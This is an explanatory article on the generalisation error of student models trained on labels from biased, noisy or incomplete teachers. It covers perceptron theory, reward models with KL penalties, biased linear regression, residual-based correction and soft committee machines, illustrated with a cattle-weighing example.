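# Generalisation error when a learner is trained by a mismatched teacher

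## The true rule, the teacher and the student

Generalisation error is a trained system's average error on inputs it did not meet in training. In supervised learning, a system infers a rule from labelled examples. Researchers call the source of the labels the teacher and the system that learns from them the student. The teacher may be a panel of human raters, an older model or a formula in a simulation. Teachers are often wrong, but the simplest theory assumes they are right apart from some noise, in which case more labels bring the error down towards zero. In knowledge distillation, engineers train a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one, including its mistakes. Companies tune chatbots on the judgements of raters who, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, may prefer an answer because it is long or reward confidence in a wrong answer.

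A mismatched teacher is one whose rule differs from the true rule, which the student will be judged by, or from what the student's training procedure assumes about the teacher. More labels may not correct the mismatch, so theorists ask how much error remains with unlimited labels and whether the student acquires its teacher's faults. Since the 1990s, statistical physicists have answered these questions exactly for some very simple students and teachers.

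### Three errors and the identity that links them

A trainee at a cattle market is learning to judge an animal's weight by eye from a foreman, who looks at each animal and calls out a figure. Nobody uses the scales during her training, but her job will later depend on how close her estimates come to the scale readings. The true rule assigns each animal its weight on the scales. The foreman is the teacher, and the trainee is the student.

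Write x for an input (here an animal), f(x) for the true rule, t(x) for the teacher's figure and s(x) for the student's, and let E[…] stand for the average over new inputs. Three errors then separate the three parties:

true error = ½ E[(f − s)²]

imitation error = ½ E[(t − s)²]

teacher error = ½ E[(f − t)²]

The factor of one half is a convenience that cancels the 2 produced by differentiating a square. Hara and Hino (2026) use these definitions in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, and Miyoshi and Okada (2006) worked with the same three quantities in *Analysis of on-line learning*. Training on the teacher's labels reduces the student's imitation error, but the goal is a low true error.

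The link between them takes two lines of algebra. The student's distance from the truth is the teacher's distance from the truth plus the student's distance from the teacher:

f − s = (f − t) + (t − s)

Squaring both sides, halving and averaging gives

true error − imitation error = teacher error + E[(f − t)(t − s)]

Hara and Hino prove this while analysing a network whose teacher lacks part of the true rule, but it holds for any three functions. If the student copies the teacher perfectly, t − s is zero for every input, so the imitation error and the last term are both zero, and the true error equals the teacher error.

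The last term measures whether the student's departures from the teacher correct the teacher's errors or add to them. If the foreman calls every animal 20 kg too heavy, the teacher error is ½ × 20² = 200. Three trainees each differ from him by 5 kg on every animal, so each has an imitation error of 12.5, and an examiner who could see only how well they matched the foreman would give them all the same mark. The first always says 5 kg less than he does, so her last term is −100 and her true error is 200 − 100 + 12.5 = 112.5, well below his. The second always says 5 kg more, so her last term is +100 and her true error is 312.5. The third is 5 kg above him half the time and 5 kg below him the other half, in no particular pattern, so her last term averages to zero and her true error is 212.5, slightly worse than the foreman's.

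A student can beat its teacher only if its disagreements with the teacher line up with the teacher's mistakes closely enough that the last term is negative and larger in size than the imitation error. For a given imitation error, the square root of the true error always lies between the difference and the sum of the square roots of the teacher error and the imitation error. The trainee who always shades the figure down and the one who always shades it up are exactly at these two limits.

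None of this can be computed from the labels alone, because the last term contains f. Hara and Hino point out that an experimenter can directly compute the gap between true and imitation error only with access to the true rule. Without that access, the experimenter needs some outside check on the teacher instead, such as weighing a few of the animals at the market.

### Random and systematic error

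The foreman would not give the same weight every time he judged the same animal. Suppose his estimates average 20 kg too high, with a standard deviation of 10 kg. If the trainee averaged a hundred of his estimates for one animal, the standard deviation of that average would be only 1 kg, but the 20 kg error would remain. Random error is the part of the label error that averages out over many labels, and systematic error is the part that remains.

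The distinction fixes what t(x) has to mean when labels are noisy: it is the teacher's average label for the input x. A student that minimises squared error over a very large number of labels is aiming at this average. If the scatter around it is pure noise, then

½ E[(label − s)²] = imitation error + ½ × (variance of the noise)

and the noise adds a constant to the measured disagreement without shifting the best student. Miyoshi and Okada's formulas contain such constants, since they add noise to the outputs of all the parties. A trainee who had learned the foreman's average perfectly would still differ from his individual calls by ½ × 10² = 50, and nobody should read that 50 as a failure to learn.

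Something similar holds for yes-or-no labels, such as whether an animal weighs more than 600 kg. Vicente, Kinouchi and Caticha, in *Statistical Mechanics of Online Learning of Drifting Concepts*, consider a teacher whose answers flip independently with a fixed probability χ. A student that disagrees with the clean answer in a fraction e of cases disagrees with the noisy one in a fraction χ + (1 − 2χ)e. If χ is 0.1, a student that always gives the clean answer appears to be wrong 10% of the time. But as long as χ is below one half, the majority label is still right when the same input is labelled many times.

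Real label errors are seldom purely random. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) distinguishes noise that is completely random, noise whose rate depends on the label, and noise whose rate also depends on the features of the example. Slips by tired annotators are completely random and probably easy to fix. Examples that are hard for any human to classify produce errors that depend on the features, and these look harder to fix. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which treats human labelling as a form of measurement, argues more broadly that much of the machine-learning literature assumes homogeneous or purely random noise, although decades of research in other fields suggests that label error often has structure. When labels are yes-or-no and the student is flexible enough to fit each kind of input separately, errors mislead it if the labels for some kind of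 input are wrong more often than right, and collecting more of those labels only makes it more confident in the wrong answer.

Whether an error is systematic also depends on whether the learner has one teacher or many. The foreman's 20 kg is systematic for a trainee who hears only him. If she learned from fifty foremen whose personal biases were as often high as low, those biases would mostly cancel out. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) describes models of this kind, in which several teachers mislabel at different rates, and at the other extreme a model in which an adversary chooses the false labels. Averaging gives no general protection against an adversary.

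Some systematic errors do little harm for some purposes. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) illustrates this with simulated scores that are all one unit too high. The scores no longer match the scale they should measure, but their order is unchanged. Similarly, a buyer who wants only the heaviest animal in a pen can still identify it from a foreman's estimates if they are all 20 kg too high.

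### Four kinds of mismatch

In the simplest mismatch, the teacher differs from the true rule, so the teacher error is above zero. The student may be able to reproduce the teacher exactly, and if it does, its error equals the teacher error. The error that remains however many labels the student receives is called its residual error, or error floor.

A different problem arises when the student cannot represent the teacher's rule. For example, the foreman might combine an animal's height with its girth, while the trainee looks only at height. No setting of her one-variable rule matches his, so her imitation error cannot fall to zero even if the foreman is perfect. Physicists call such a rule unlearnable for that student. Hara and Hino stress that this failure is easy to confuse with that of a wrong teacher, since in both the training curve can flatten while the true error stays high. Extra capacity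 helps a student that has too little, but it may bring almost no gain when the teacher is wrong, because the student will only copy the same mistakes more faithfully.

The teacher may also change. A foreman whose standards shift over the season gives the trainee contradictory labels, and the oldest describe a rule he no longer follows. A student that retains these old labels well is therefore at a disadvantage. Its error depends on how fast it can follow the teacher relative to how fast the teacher changes, and in many such models the error settles at a steady level above zero.

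Finally, the student may misunderstand how the labels are produced. Suppose the foreman calls out the weight of the carcass after slaughter, and the trainee takes it for the weight of the live animal. Even if his judgement is excellent, she fails because she misunderstands what he is estimating. A trainee who knew his habit could convert every figure. Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that the true process that produces the labels is not among those the learner considers. Theoretical work usually assumes that this problem does not arise. *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (2025) describes the standard scenario as one in which the teacher provides the data together with partial information about the model that generated them. A human rater does not provide that information, so whoever designs the student has to guess how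 the labels are produced.

The four can occur together, and which one to blame sometimes depends on how we describe the case. If we treat each preference as a judgement of quality, a rater who prefers long answers is a wrong teacher. We could equally say that the rater accurately reports what they like and the student mistakes this for a judgement of quality.

### The perceptron and on-line learning

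The models that physicists can solve exactly are mostly built on the perceptron, the simplest artificial neural network. It multiplies each of N input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the sum, +1 or −1. A linear perceptron leaves out the last step and outputs the sum itself. The weights form a vector with N components, so that a teacher perceptron with weights B and a student perceptron with weights J are two arrows in an N-dimensional space. Their overlap is the cosine of the angle between them,

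ρ = B·J / (|B| |J|)

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

For perceptrons with ±1 outputs, the overlap determines the error completely. Each weight vector stands at right angles to a plane that cuts the sphere of possible inputs into a +1 half and a −1 half. If the angle between the two vectors is θ, then so is the angle between the two planes, and student and teacher disagree only on inputs that fall in the two wedges between the planes. When inputs are spread evenly over the sphere, these wedges take up a fraction θ/π of it. Hence Vicente and colleagues' formula:

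probability of disagreement = arccos(ρ)/π

An overlap of 0 gives an error of one half, the same as guessing. An overlap of 0.9 still leaves an error of about 14%, and 0.99 leaves 4.5%. Near perfect alignment, the error shrinks with the square root of 1 − ρ, so halving it means cutting 1 − ρ to a quarter. For ±1 outputs, half the mean squared difference is twice the probability of disagreement, so the identity of the three errors carries over with a change of scale. For linear perceptrons, the error also depends on the lengths of the vectors. With a true rule of length 1 and a student of length l, the noise-free true error in Miyoshi and Okada's model is ½(1 + l² − 2ρl), where ρ is now the overlap between the student and the true rule.

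There are two main ways to train such a student. In batch learning it has a stock of examples and adjusts its weights, over and over, to reduce the error on all of them. In on-line learning each example arrives, changes the weights a little and goes in the bin. For a linear perceptron the change is

new J = J + η (t − s) x

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If the student's output is too low, the step moves its weights towards the input, and if too high, away from it. The student never gets to fit every past example, but it needs no storage, and old labels lose their influence by themselves. Vicente and colleagues regard it as the natural approach to a changing teacher for that reason: there is little sense in fitting old data that may already be irrelevant.

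On-line learning also appeals to theorists because two or three equations are often enough to describe it, even for a student with a million weights. In the linear case, the student's response to an example depends only on its own weighted sum and the teacher's. Each is a sum of very many small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem the two together follow a Gaussian distribution, whose shape depends only on the overlap and the lengths of the two vectors. These few quantities therefore determine the average step and, apart from random fluctuations, their own next values. A single example shifts the overlap by an amount of order 1/N, so it takes on the order of N examples to move it appreciably. Over that many examples, the random effects largely cancel, leaving fluctuations of order 1/√N, or about one per cent with 10,000 weights. As N goes to infinity, the fluctuations disappear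 and the overlap follows a smooth, predictable path given by a few differential equations, with time measured in examples divided by N.

*A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) applies the argument beyond single perceptrons to a wider family of networks, provided that only the input dimension grows large. According to *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026), mathematicians have proved it for two-layer networks with few hidden units. The paper assumes that it also holds for networks whose width grows with the input dimension.

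### Policies, reward models and the KL penalty

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains how this applies to language models. The situation is the prompt, the action is the whole answer, and one reward usually covers the entire answer. During this kind of training, the policy produces its own answers and receives scores for them, without being given correct answers to copy.

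The scores come from a reward model. Human raters pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and engineers train a model to score the preferred answer higher. This model is typically a language model with an extra output that yields a single number. It is first the student of the raters and then the teacher of the policy. Its score is the proxy reward, and the true reward is the value that the score should measure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility, and recommends testing the model on comparisons not used in training and on the behaviour it leads to.

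To get from choices to scores one needs an assumption about how raters choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If two answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of the reward difference. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training picks the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change these probabilities, so the absolute level is arbitrary. When the choices follow the model, a large body of statistical work, cited in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), shows that the fit recovers the true parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the model assumes that preferences are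 transitive, that a single number determines them, that only the difference between the numbers matters, and that there are no effects of the individual annotator. It adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. Bradley–Terry treats every odd choice by a rater as random error. If all raters give a bonus for length, their choices can still fit the formula perfectly, with the bonus included in the reward, so the quality of the fit does not reveal the bonus.

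Because the proxy reward is imperfect, engineers rarely let a policy pursue it without restraint. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and maximise

E[r] − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The KL divergence is the average, over the trained policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new probability and its starting probability. It is zero if nothing has changed. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalises change, so a large β keeps the policy near its start. Lambert derives the exact form of the best policy under this objective, in which each answer's probability is its starting probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the better-scored answer ends up with 73% of the probability when β = 1, and the odds in its favour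 are about 22,000 to 1 when β = 0.1. An answer that the reward model overrates by δ gains a factor of exp(δ/β) over an answer that it scores correctly.

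## Linear regression on the outputs of a biased teacher

Linear regression is the plainest case of a wrong teacher, and the student's error has an exact formula at every sample size. Each example has d input numbers, which form a vector x. The true outcome is

y = x·w + ε

where w holds the true weights and ε is noise with variance σ². A teacher labels the same kind of input with

t = x·(w + δ) + ξ

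The vector δ is the teacher's systematic error, and ξ is its random error, with variance τ². The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ. The student fits its weights to n labels by least squares. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) compares a student trained on the teacher's labels with one trained on true outcomes.

### The error floor and the crossover

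Let X be the matrix with one row per training example, and let t and ξ now stand for the whole lists of labels and label errors. The least-squares weights are

(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀt = w + δ + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀξ

The student therefore misses the true weights by δ, which does not depend on n, plus a term that comes from the noise. The noise term averages to zero, so squaring the sum leaves no cross term. For given inputs, its covariance matrix is τ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. With Gaussian inputs, the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹/(n − d − 1), a standard result that holds when n is above d + 1. To turn errors in the weights into errors in the predictions, one multiplies by Σ and adds up the diagonal. Since ΣΣ⁻¹ is the identity matrix, the sum is d, and

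risk with teacher labels = δᵀΣδ + τ²d/(n − d − 1)

risk with true outcomes = σ²d/(n − d − 1)

The risk here is the mean squared distance from the noise-free rule x·w, without the factor of one half, so it is twice the true error defined earlier. On the same scale, δᵀΣδ is the teacher error and τ²d/(n − d − 1) is the student's average imitation error. More labels reduce only the imitation error. The student's departures from its teacher are uncorrelated with the teacher's mistakes, so the two errors add on average, and the student's average risk is always slightly higher than its teacher's.

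Teacher labels can still be the better choice, because they often scatter less than outcomes do. A model's prediction already averages over many past outcomes. If τ² is below σ², the two risks are equal at

n = d + 1 + d(σ² − τ²)/(δᵀΣδ)

and true outcomes win at any larger n. Take 20 inputs, σ² = 1, τ² = 0.25 and δᵀΣδ = 0.05. The crossover is then at 21 + 20 × 0.75/0.05 = 321 examples. The table gives the risks at that point and on either side of it, together with those of a student that blends the two kinds of label.

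| Examples | Teacher labels | True outcomes | Best blend | Teacher's weight in the blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.067 | 67% |
| 321 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.033 | 50% |
| 1,021 | 0.055 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 27% |

The teacher's labels halve the risk with 121 examples but nearly triple it with 1,021, and no number of additional labels from the teacher can bring it below 0.05. The crossover is very sensitive to the bias. Halving every component of δ cuts δᵀΣδ to a quarter and moves the crossover from 321 to 1,221 examples. If the teacher made no random errors, the learner would recover the teacher's rule exactly from 20 examples, and further labels would add no information.

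### Mixing teacher labels with outcomes

The blend in the table assumes that every input comes with both labels and that their random errors are independent. The student trains on (1 − q)y + qt, and Sudjianto and Burakov's formula for its risk becomes

q²δᵀΣδ + [(1 − q)²σ² + q²τ²] × d/(n − d − 1)

When n is small, noise dominates, and averaging two noisy labels helps a lot. As n grows, the noise term shrinks but the bias term remains, so the best q goes to zero.

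In practice, the two kinds of label often belong to different inputs, and engineers pool them. If a fixed share p of the pool comes from the teacher, the student's target weights become w + pδ, which leaves an error floor of p²δᵀΣδ. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) established this kind of floor for regression on mixed real and synthetic data. It also reports that giving the synthetic examples less weight does not generally help unless their share eventually shrinks to zero. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) finds the same floor for a student that sees each example once and takes ever smaller steps, and shows that the floor depends on the order of the data. If the student trains on all the teacher's labels first and on true outcomes afterwards, the teacher affects only the second stage's starting point. The second stage gradually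 erases that influence, and the floor disappears.

### Tests outside the formula

Sudjianto and Burakov checked their formulas on a small problem with five inputs, drawing 20,000 training sets for each setting. Of 36 simulated averages, 34 had 95% intervals that contained the formulas' values. The predicted crossover was at 18.6 examples, and the predicted floor was 0.238. When inputs had heavier tails than a Gaussian and data were scarce, the risk was higher than predicted. For a student trained on outcomes, the simulated risk was 35% above the formula's value at 12 examples and 7% above it at 95.

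A further experiment used a problem that breaks all the assumptions, predicting which credit-card complaints would end with the company paying the customer. The teacher was a logistic regression on the words of the complaint, fitted to cases from 2015–2018. The students were two copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, each trained on 64,000 complaints from 2019–2023. One learned from the teacher's probabilities and the other from what the companies had done. All three were tested on 10,000 later complaints, where missing a complaint that ended in payment counted four times as much as an unnecessary review. The teacher's loss was 90.0 units per 1,000 complaints, compared with 89.6 for the student trained on the teacher and 82.7 for the student trained on outcomes.

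One would expect this pattern well past the crossover, but the test used a single training size and so could not locate the crossover. It also used only one training run per student. The two students' mean squared errors on the probabilities differed by 0.0020, with a 95% interval that just included zero. A third model provides perhaps more persuasive evidence. It was the same language model with its weights frozen and a simple logistic regression on top, trained on outcomes, and it beat the fully adapted student of the biased teacher by 4.2 units per 1,000, with an interval from 0.9 to 7.6.

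Language models show a similar crossover when trained from scratch. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that ordinary supervised training always beats distillation once the student has enough compute or data. Larger students need more compute to reach that point.

### Shifted inputs

So far, the training and test inputs have had the same distribution. Suppose instead that the student trains on inputs with covariance Σ and is tested on inputs with covariance Σ′. With unlimited teacher labels it still learns w + δ, but its risk is now δᵀΣ′δ. If δ lies in a direction in which the training inputs barely vary, the teacher's bias has little effect on the training labels. But if the test inputs have ten times the variance in that direction, the risk floor is ten times as high.

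A teacher fitted to its own data is prone to this problem because it tends to err most where it had little data. Wang (2023), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift*, gives a small example. Kernel ridge regression fits a flexible curve to data and penalises large swings, so a heavy penalty flattens the curve. The true function was one period of a cosine wave. Five sixths of the labelled inputs came from the left half of the wave, while five sixths of the inputs that mattered to the student came from the right half. On inputs like the labelled ones, small, medium and large penalties gave errors of 0.021, 0.013 and 0.046. On the inputs that mattered, the errors were 0.017, 0.024 and 0.100. Anyone who tuned the teacher on its own data would pick the medium penalty, whose error on the inputs that mattered was about 40% higher than that of the small penalty.

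Wang proposes giving the teacher a smaller regularisation penalty than the one that would make its own predictions most accurate. This increases the teacher's variance but reduces its bias, which does much more damage when the teacher's predictions serve as labels for choosing among other models.

### Using the teacher on the student's residuals

One can also leave the teacher as biased as it is and give it a different job. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, consider labelled source inputs, for which the true outcomes are known, and unlabelled target inputs, on which the student has to perform. Their teacher is a fitting procedure that turns any set of labelled data into a function, with a built-in bias. In the usual approach, which they call student matching, the teacher learns from the source outcomes and predicts a label for every target input, and the student trains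 on these predictions. In their alternative, the teacher estimates the student's residuals, the differences between the student's outputs and the true outcomes. For squared error, it works as follows:

1. Compute the student's residual, its output minus the true outcome, at every source input.
2. Fit the teacher to these residuals as if they were labels.
3. Let the fitted teacher predict the student's residual at every target input.
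4. Subtract a fraction η of the predicted residual from the student's current output there.
5. Refit the student to the corrected values, under a penalty γ of its own, and go back to the first step.

The procedure ends when a round leaves the student unchanged. Yamamoto and Wainwright show that the possible end points do not depend on η, and give conditions on the teacher under which the rounds converge.

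This helps because the teacher misses the same fraction of the residual in every round, while the residual itself shrinks. For example, if a teacher recovers only 80% of any pattern in its data and the true value at some input is 100, a student that matches the teacher learns 80 and stays there. A student that instead uses the teacher to estimate its residual, starting at 0 with η = 1 and no noise or penalty, has a residual of −100. The teacher estimates −80, so the student moves to 80. The remaining residual is −20, which the teacher estimates as −16, so the student moves to 96, and then to 99.2 in the next round.

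Kernel ridge regression behaves much like this imaginary teacher, except that the share it recovers varies. In Yamamoto and Wainwright's construction, the true rule splits into separate directions. Write v for the strength with which the source inputs vary along one of them, v′ for the same strength in the target inputs, and λ for the teacher's penalty. The teacher recovers a share v/(v + λ). The share of the true signal that the student ends up missing is then

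matching: λ/(v + λ) + [v/(v + λ)] × γ/(v′ + γ)

residuals: γ/(c + γ), where c = v′v/(v + λ)

As γ approaches zero, the second term of the loss for matching vanishes but the first stays the same, while the whole loss for the residual method vanishes. With v = v′ = 1, λ = 0.25 and γ = 0.01, matching loses 20.8% of the signal and the residual method loses 1.2%. The student cannot set γ to zero at first, because a small penalty also lets in more noise, but it can lower γ as the data grow.

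Their main theorem makes this precise for a teacher with a fixed penalty λ > 0 and a student that may choose any γ. The strength of the k-th direction falls off as k^(−2a) in the source inputs and as k^(−2b) in the target inputs, with a above ½ and b between ½ and a + ½. The source sample must satisfy n ≥ λ^(−1−1/(2a)). The true rule lies in the function space of the kernel, with a norm of at most R, and the outcomes have noise variance σ². For suitable kernels and inputs of this kind, the worst-case mean squared error of the residual method is at most a constant times

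R² × (σ²/(nR²))^(2b/(2a + 1))

while that of matching stays above a constant times R², however many examples there are and whatever γ the student uses. The theorem adds that, with as many target inputs as source inputs and enough of both, no method that uses the same data can improve on the first rate by more than a constant factor.

The exponent also shows how the shift in inputs changes the benefit of more data. With a = b = 1 there is no shift, and ten times the data cuts the error by a factor of 4.6. With a = 1 and b = 0.75, the factor is 3.2 for labels on the source inputs, compared with 4.0 for labels on the target inputs. With b = 1.25, the factors are 6.8 and 5.2 respectively. A shift can therefore help if the source inputs vary more in the finer directions than the target inputs do, because they then reveal more about those directions than the student will need.

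The constant floor for matching comes from holding the teacher's penalty λ fixed. The floor shrinks to zero with λ, so an engineer who could tune the teacher would lower λ as the data grew. The theorem also has the teacher and the student use the same kernel, and one could fit the student directly to the source outcomes without a teacher. The result is best read as a comparison of two ways to use a teacher that one can run but not adjust.

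The kind of bias matters too. A teacher that shrinks every pattern makes small mistakes on small residuals, but a teacher that adds 20 kg to every estimate also adds 20 kg to its estimates of residuals. The rounds stop when it estimates the residual as zero, which leaves the student 20 kg too low.

Yamamoto and Wainwright's simulations suggest that the residual method's advantage over matching does not depend on the exact conditions of the theorem. In the first set, the target inputs followed a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the source inputs followed a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1. The error of the residual method fell at the predicted rate, while that of matching levelled off. In the second set, the teacher used a smoother kernel than the student, and the source inputs followed three Beta distributions, one of them identical to the target distribution. The error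 of matching levelled off in all three cases, so this can happen even without a shift between source and target inputs. The third set replaced both kernels with neural networks and gave the teacher only two hidden units. The residual method kept improving with more data, while matching levelled off at a much higher error.

The results on real images are more mixed. ImageNette is a collection of 13,394 photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. A standard image network reduced each photograph to 40 numbers, which served as inputs to the student, a simple linear classifier. The teachers were small neural networks with a first layer of 4 or 16 units, and the narrower one had the stronger bias. The target images were pixelated or blurred versions at five levels of corruption. Over 100 random splits of the data, matching had a slightly lower loss when the corruption was mild. When it was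 more severe, the residual method had the lower loss, with both teachers on pixelated images and mostly with the narrower teacher on blurred ones. On clean images the classifier's loss was only about 0.07, so a biased teacher could do little harm and the more elaborate residual method brought no benefit.

### Why some true outcomes are necessary

The first step of the residual method uses the true outcomes at the source inputs, so a student that sees only the teacher's labels cannot take it. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that no other procedure can make up for the missing outcomes. Adding any function h to the true rule and subtracting it from the teacher's error leaves every label unchanged. In the linear model, a teacher with error δ when the true weights are w produces the same labels as a perfect teacher when the true weights are w + δ, so even unlimited labels cannot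 distinguish the two cases. Some students filter out the part of a teacher's error that they cannot represent, but Li and Cai construct a case in which the labels are not enough to determine whether such a student is better or worse than its teacher.

A few true outcomes can be enough to correct a biased teacher if the quantity of interest is simple, such as a mean. Suppose the foreman at a cattle market estimates the weights of 10,000 animals, and his estimates average 620 kg. The market weighs 25 of the animals, chosen at random, and finds that his estimates are 20 kg too high on average. The corrected mean is 600 kg. If his errors have a standard deviation of 10 kg, the corrected mean has a standard error of about 2 kg. If the animals' weights have a standard deviation of 60 kg, the mean of the 25 weighings alone would have a standard error of 12 kg. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered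 inference, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased even when the predictions are biased. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) traces the method to older work on survey sampling and calculates the bias that remains without the correction. If the market weighed a tenth of its animals and used the foreman's uncorrected estimates for the rest, its mean would keep nine tenths of his bias, or 18 kg.

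Correcting a whole rule takes more true outcomes than correcting an average, and the number depends on how complicated the teacher's error is. In the earlier linear example, with 20 inputs and σ² = 1, suppose the teacher has no random error, so the student learns its rule exactly. If the bias involves only two of the inputs, and the experimenter knows which, 121 true outcomes are enough to estimate and subtract it with a remaining risk of 2/118, or about 0.017. Training on those outcomes alone would leave a risk of 0.20. If the bias may involve all 20 inputs in any combination, estimating it by least squares from the same 121 outcomes also leaves a risk of 0.20, so the teacher's labels give no improvement. Li and Cai find something similar when a student has several teachers to choose from: the number of true outcomes required depends on the directions that the teachers' labels leave unresolved.

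## A network taught by a teacher that lacks part of the true rule

A teacher may be unable to express part of the true rule, unlike a biased linear teacher, which uses the right inputs with the wrong weights. The foreman at the cattle market, for example, judges by height and girth and has never learned to allow for muscle density. Hara and Hino study this case with three neural networks, which represent the true rule, the teacher and the student. They prove that the missing part does not affect training or the imitation error, but always raises the true error.

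### The missing factor

Each of the three networks has one layer of hidden units. Like a perceptron, a hidden unit computes a weighted sum h of its inputs, but it outputs g(h) = erf(h/√2), an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, instead of the sign of h. The network adds up these outputs and divides by the square root of the number of hidden units. Physicists call it a soft committee machine because every hidden unit's output counts equally. The true rule has M hidden units and the student has K, so M measures the rule's complexity and K measures the student's capacity.

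The units of the true rule form two equal groups. With the values that Hara and Hino use in their calculations, each unit in the first group has the sum

h = √0.5 U₁ + √0.5 ε + √δ U₃

Units in the first group share U₁, units in the second group share U₂, and both groups share U₃. Each unit also has its own ε. These quantities are the components of the input along mutually perpendicular directions, so for Gaussian inputs they are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

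The teacher has the same number of units in the same two groups, but its sums lack the last term. The mismatch strength is δ. At δ = 0.15, the largest value in the calculations, the missing term accounts for 13% of the variance of each sum.

### Six averages

The student learns on-line from the teacher's outputs. After each example x, the weights of a student unit with sum h change by

(η/N) (t − s) g′(h) x

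where g′ is the slope of g and N is the number of inputs. As with the perceptron, a few averages describe the training when N is large. Hara and Hino use three for each group: the covariance r between the sums of a student unit and a teacher unit, the variance q of a student unit's sum, and the covariance between the sums of two student units. The equation for r is

dr/dα = η E[(t − s) g′(h) y]

where α is the number of examples divided by N, and y is the sum of a teacher unit in the same group. So r grows as long as the teacher's output tends to exceed the student's when y is positive. The other two equations have a similar form, with an extra term in η² because every step adds some length to the weights, even in a useless direction.

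The averages then give the errors exactly. If u and v are two Gaussian sums with variances V and W and covariance C,

E[g(u)g(v)] = (2/π) arcsin( C / √((1 + V)(1 + W)) )

### Why the true error rises while training stays the same

The training step uses the input and the outputs of the teacher and the student. The mismatch δ appears only in the true rule, which the step does not use. Two students that start with the same weights and see the same inputs therefore take identical steps and have identical imitation errors at every moment, whether δ is 0 or 0.15. This half of the theorem does not depend on the six averages, and it would hold for any network.

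For the other half, write f for the true rule, as before, and expand the square:

true error = ½E[f²] − E[fs] + ½E[s²]

The last term does not involve δ. The first is a sum over pairs of hidden units in the true rule, and the arcsine formula gives the contribution of each pair. The fraction inside the arcsine is

- (1 + δ)/(2 + δ) for a unit paired with itself
- (0.5 + δ)/(2 + δ) for two units in the same group
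- δ/(2 + δ) for two units in different groups

The numerator is always smaller than the denominator, so adding the same amount to both raises the fraction, and E[f²] rises strictly with δ.

The middle term pairs units of the true rule with units of the student. The teacher's labels are unrelated to U₃, so the student never learns it, and the covariance between the units stays at r. But the variance of the true unit's sum grows by δ, so the fraction r/√((2 + δ)(1 + q)) shrinks. Because g flattens out at both ends, a unit responds less to the factors the student has learned when U₃ moves its sum towards either end. As long as r is not negative, E[fs] cannot rise, and the true error must rise.

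The rise is roughly proportional to the complexity of the rule. M hidden units make M² pairs, and U₃ links all of them. Dividing the network's output by √M divides its square by M, so the growth is proportional to M. The table shows the increase in ½E[f²] calculated from the formulas.

| Hidden units in the true rule | Mismatch 0.05 | Mismatch 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.035 |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.114 |
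| 12 | 0.081 | 0.233 |

### Where imitation succeeds and the task fails

Hara and Hino solved the equations for true rules with 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 hidden units and students with 1 to 8. With no mismatch, the equations give the same value for the imitation error and the true error. On the most complex rule, the one-unit student has an error of about 0.34, while the error of large students falls to about 0.09. A single unit can follow only one of the two groups, and the formulas give 0.33 as the lowest error for any student that has learned U₁ but not U₂.

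At δ = 0.15, the true error on the most complex rule exceeds the imitation error by about 0.27. The gap hardly depends on the student's size, since 0.23 of it is the increase in ½E[f²]. Even a student that imitates as well as these equations permit has a true error of about 0.35, about the same as that of a one-unit student with no missing factor.

In their map of the failures, Hara and Hino count imitation as successful if its error is at most 0.15, and the task as successful if the true error is at most 0.18. With no mismatch, students either succeed at both or fail at both, and only small students fail. As δ grows, a region appears where imitation succeeds but the task fails, first for the most complex rules and then for simpler ones. The formulas suggest where the edge of this region must lie. At δ = 0.15, a student making the best possible use of U₁ and U₂ would have a true error of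 0.17 on a rule with four units and 0.22 on one with six. At δ = 0.05, its true error would still be just within the 0.18 limit on a rule with twelve units.

The thresholds are arbitrary, and Hara and Hino base their conclusions on the errors themselves. Because they solved the training equations only once for each pair of sizes and then computed the true error for each value of δ, the unchanged imitation errors on the maps illustrate the theorem but do not test it.

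### The effects of the simplifications

The six averages leave out some of what a real student could learn, including the private direction ε of each teacher unit. The equations assume that the student never learns these directions, so it cannot predict the part of the teacher's output that comes from them. Its imitation error is therefore at least 0.086 at every complexity, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.09. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019) studies the full equations, which track every pair of units separately. Under these equations, a student with at least as many units as its teacher eventually reaches an imitation error of zero if the labels have no noise. Its units first respond alike to all the teacher's units, often for a long time. Each then specialises in one teacher unit, and the error drops sharply.

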